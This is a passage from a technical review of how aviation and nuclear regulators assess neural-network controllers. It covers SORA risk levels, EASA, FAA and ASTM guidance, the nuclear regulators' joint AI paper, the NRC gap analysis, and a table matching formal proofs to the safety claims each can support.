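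The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) grades the flight rather than the equipment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it, and version 2.5 dates from 2024. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the population below to work out the risk to people on the ground, and uses the airspace to work out the risk to other aircraft. Together these risks give a level from I to VI, which determines how strong the evidence must be for each safety objective on a list. The operator must also show that the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas.

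Each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable rate of losing control, from once in ten flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI. Showing with 95% confidence that a drone meets the rate takes 300 flight hours without a loss of control for level II, 30,000 for level IV and 3 million for level VI. Flight tests may therefore be enough for a light drone over farmland, and a proof would be most useful for showing that the drone stays inside its permitted area. The Delft team's most reliable network had flown for about 15 minutes in total, far less than the 300 hours needed for level II.

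| Document | Operating domain | Data | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Applicant must define it | Complete, accurate and representative | Small input changes, abnormal conditions, bounds on generalization |
| Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | Set through requirements on the system and network | Quality criteria, separate sets for training, validation and testing | Network must meet its requirements before and after installation |
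| FAA characteristics | Behavior inside and outside it | Must cover all valid inputs | Sensitivity, expected error, confidence |
| ASTM F3269 | Limits that the monitor enforces | No data requirement for the untrusted function | Falls on the monitor, switch and backup |
| SORA | People below, airspace and flight volume | No separate rules for training data | Evidence graded by the risk of the flight |

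None of these documents requires a Lyapunov proof for approval. The ordinary airworthiness rules cover an aircraft's stability, whatever kind of controller it has. A draft ISO/IEC standard on the robustness of neural networks uses "stability" in a different sense, defining it as the ability to give an unchanging output when the input is perturbed. This is low sensitivity to the input, whereas a control loop is stable if it returns to its operating point.

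### Where formal methods count as evidence

DO-333, a supplement to the DO-178C standard, allows engineers to replace some tests of conventional airborne software with formal proofs. The position on neural networks is less settled. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behavior. The demonstration network estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. This task involves no feedback loop, but the study still names scalability as an obstacle.

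An engineer who replaces tests with a proof must also justify relying on the verifier. Under the existing airborne rules, a tool must be qualified if it could miss an error and nobody checks its output. A small program that checks the verifier's proofs would probably be much easier to qualify than the verifier.

IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for systems that shut a plant down when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues note that it does not consider neural networks in that role. They point to newer documents on machine learning, including the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which they say recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. Part 2 of the 24029 series is entirely about using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A draft ISO/IEC document on testing AI also lists theorem proving and model checking among its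 methods.

TR 5469 sorts AI components into three groups: those engineers can develop under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist yet. Fink and colleagues also draw a division of work from the new documents. A safety engineer derives requirements from a risk analysis, a control engineer makes them concrete, and a specialist in formal methods translates them for the verifier. The three usually have to repeat these steps several times.

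### Inside or outside the protection system

*Safety classification* sorts equipment by how much the plant's safety depends on it. IEC 61511 gives a simple version for process plants. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they develop it to the standard for safety systems. The shutdown system must therefore be reliable enough to handle failures at that rate. Since this approach doesn't rely on a safety claim for the ordinary controller, engineers don't need to make one for a neural network used as that controller.

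In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes the loop that runs a reactor's process from the loop that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Bye thinks a learned controller could be acceptable in the process loop if engineers confine its inputs and outputs and test it for that use, and if safety systems limit the consequences of failure. The safety loop relies on diverse equipment, analog backups and formal methods. The industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment there, and Bye does not think it is ready for AI.

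A neural network would have to be much more reliable in a reactor's protection system than in its power controller. Suppose a neural power controller drives the reactor past a limit once in ten years, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The two would fail together about once in 100,000 years. If the network were part of the protection system, it could fail in only one of 10,000 emergencies. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure.

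This calculation depends on three conditions. The control and protection systems must not fail from a common cause, such as a shared sensor. The protection system must act faster than the controller can add reactivity. And the controller must not require the protection system to act too often. *CNSC, ONR and NRC's Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes how an AI system outside the control loop could also place extra demands on the safety systems. If it recommended less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine could trip more often, causing more reactor trips.

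Conventional equipment can enforce the second condition by limiting how far and how fast the rods can move. Similarly, the remote system in the PUR-1 test moved only an auxiliary rod. The three regulators recommend such limits on an AI component's outputs because trust can then be based on the surrounding architecture.

### What the nuclear regulators have published

The joint paper sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. The most demanding combination is a serious failure with little time for a person to intervene, and the regulators mention AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as possible examples. A power controller outside the protection system therefore still needs scrutiny, and the engineer has to show that its failures are tolerable.

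The paper's most important statement for verification is that no current method can quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The regulators conclude that the component's integrity may have to come from the architecture around it. They also say that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems, and that a simpler technology is often better.

Researchers can calculate failure rates for neural controllers, but only under stated assumptions. About 4.6 million successful runs would support a claimed failure rate of one in a million under the method that Cao and colleagues used for their quadrotor networks. That rate is close to those Bye considers normal for nuclear control. A fast simulator could complete that many runs. It is harder to show that the simulator and the chosen mix of scenarios are accurate enough to support such a claim, and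 on this point the regulators' statement still looks right.

Failure rates are also hard to assign to conventional software, and DO-178C does not assign them. Engineers accept such software because they can read its design and trace it to requirements. They cannot do this with a trained network, and regulators are cautious because it lacks both a failure rate and a traceable design.

The joint paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meanwhile commissioned a review of its own rules from the Southwest Research Institute. The review, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and NRC summarizes the result as a framework that is "generally sufficient," with some areas that need clarification. The reviewers found possible gaps in 71 guides. Nuclear Engineering International explains the eight categories:

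| Possible gap | The question AI raises |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person carries out a task |
| Special computations | Guidance is insufficient to evaluate calculations by AI |
| Tests before and at start-up | Programs may leave out AI systems and their particular risks |
| Habitability | Rules protect people in a control room that may be empty |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the checking |
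| Safety-related software | Existing guides apply but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | Operators' roles and handovers may change |

Most of these concern who does a job rather than how a network behaves in a feedback loop. The reviewers recommended fail-safe designs that detect inputs unlike the training data, recognize anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. They found few direct conflicts with the regulations. One arises with models of emergency core cooling, because the rules require physics-based methods for them.

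An NRC working group then considered how to fill the gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the group preferred new guidance documents, chosen to suit each use. Its least preferred options included new rulemaking, reliance on consensus AI standards, and making no changes. The NRC is now replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026) page.

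The consultancy Adelard wrote *Adelard's Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard recommends analyzing the whole system before the AI component, and says that assuring a network that keeps learning in service is probably infeasible in most cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formed a working group on AI in operating plants and, according to NRC slides, was preparing guidance in 2023 that would cover verification and validation.

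The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tried out a mock safety case with regulators, operators and technologists for an AI system that detects anomalies in plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports the findings. The participants wanted tight boundaries to keep the system within its training conditions, and conventional rules or physics models to check its output. They concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough for uses with serious consequences.

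### Are the existing nuclear rules enough?

The argument for the existing rules is that they mostly specify what a plant must achieve and leave the choice of technology open. Bye agrees with this principle and argues that the requirements for checking a system should not depend on the technology inside it. On this view, a neural controller needs no special law. Its owner must show the same level of safety as for any other controller, and the regulator refuses approval if the owner cannot do so.

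In an opinion article in Fierce Network, communications analyst Stephen Saunders calls this a category error. He argues that AI learns, changes and fails differently from ordinary software, and that safety-critical AI needs its own regulation. He welcomes the NRC's recent research on verifying AI but warns that the agency is losing the capacity to refuse applications, citing a proposed budget cut of about 8% and the loss of nearly 200 posts.

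Part of the argument about learning is weaker than it sounds for control loops, because a controller's weights normally stay fixed in operation. The regulators' documents support the rest of the argument better than the article does. The joint paper says that existing standards were not written with AI in mind and that many established checks may be inadequate. The NRC's working group observed that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

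The two sides are partly answering different questions. The NRC appears to have the legal power to assess and reject a neural controller, but it lacks an agreed method for deciding how much evidence is enough. This gap may not matter much for a controller outside the protection system, since the safety argument rests on conventional equipment. But in practice the existing rules bar neural networks from the protection system itself, because nobody can yet supply the evidence. The critics' concern about staffing is more serious, since rules that depend on case-by-case judgment need people who can make those judgments.

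Aviation regulators have been more willing than nuclear regulators to admit that their methods are insufficient. One likely reason is that many aircraft functions have no equivalent of a reactor trip.

### Which claim each proof can support

| Proof | Claim it can support | Where it is relevant | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz or robustness bound | Small measurement errors change the command only slightly | FAA's sensitivity, EASA's robustness, "stability" in the ISO/IEC draft | Size of sensor errors, stability of the loop |
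| Output bounds over a set of inputs | Commands stay within stated limits | Intended behavior within the operating domain | That those limits are safe for the plant |
| Reachable sets | The machine avoids a hazard for a fixed time | Hazard analysis of the whole system | Accuracy of the plant model, safety afterwards |
| Lyapunov function | The machine returns to its operating point from a stated region | Ordinary requirements for stable control | Accuracy of the model, sensing and timing |
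| Barrier function for a monitor and backup | The machine stays in its safe region whatever the network commands | ASTM F3269, containment under SORA | Reliable sensors, timely switching |
| Bound on rounding errors | The installed code matches the verified network | EASA's rules on conversion, draft ARP6983 | Correct compiler and hardware |
| Statistical bound from random runs | Failures are rarer than a stated rate | EASA's bounds on generalization | That operation resembles the test runs |

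Engineers can sometimes support a claim more simply than by proving something about the network. On a reactor, a conventional limiter on rod speed keeps commands within range whatever the network's weights are, and existing standards cover such equipment. Proofs about the network would then mainly help the operator by making unnecessary shutdowns less likely. A drone has less independent equipment to fall back on, so its safety argument has to rely more on proofs about the closed loop.
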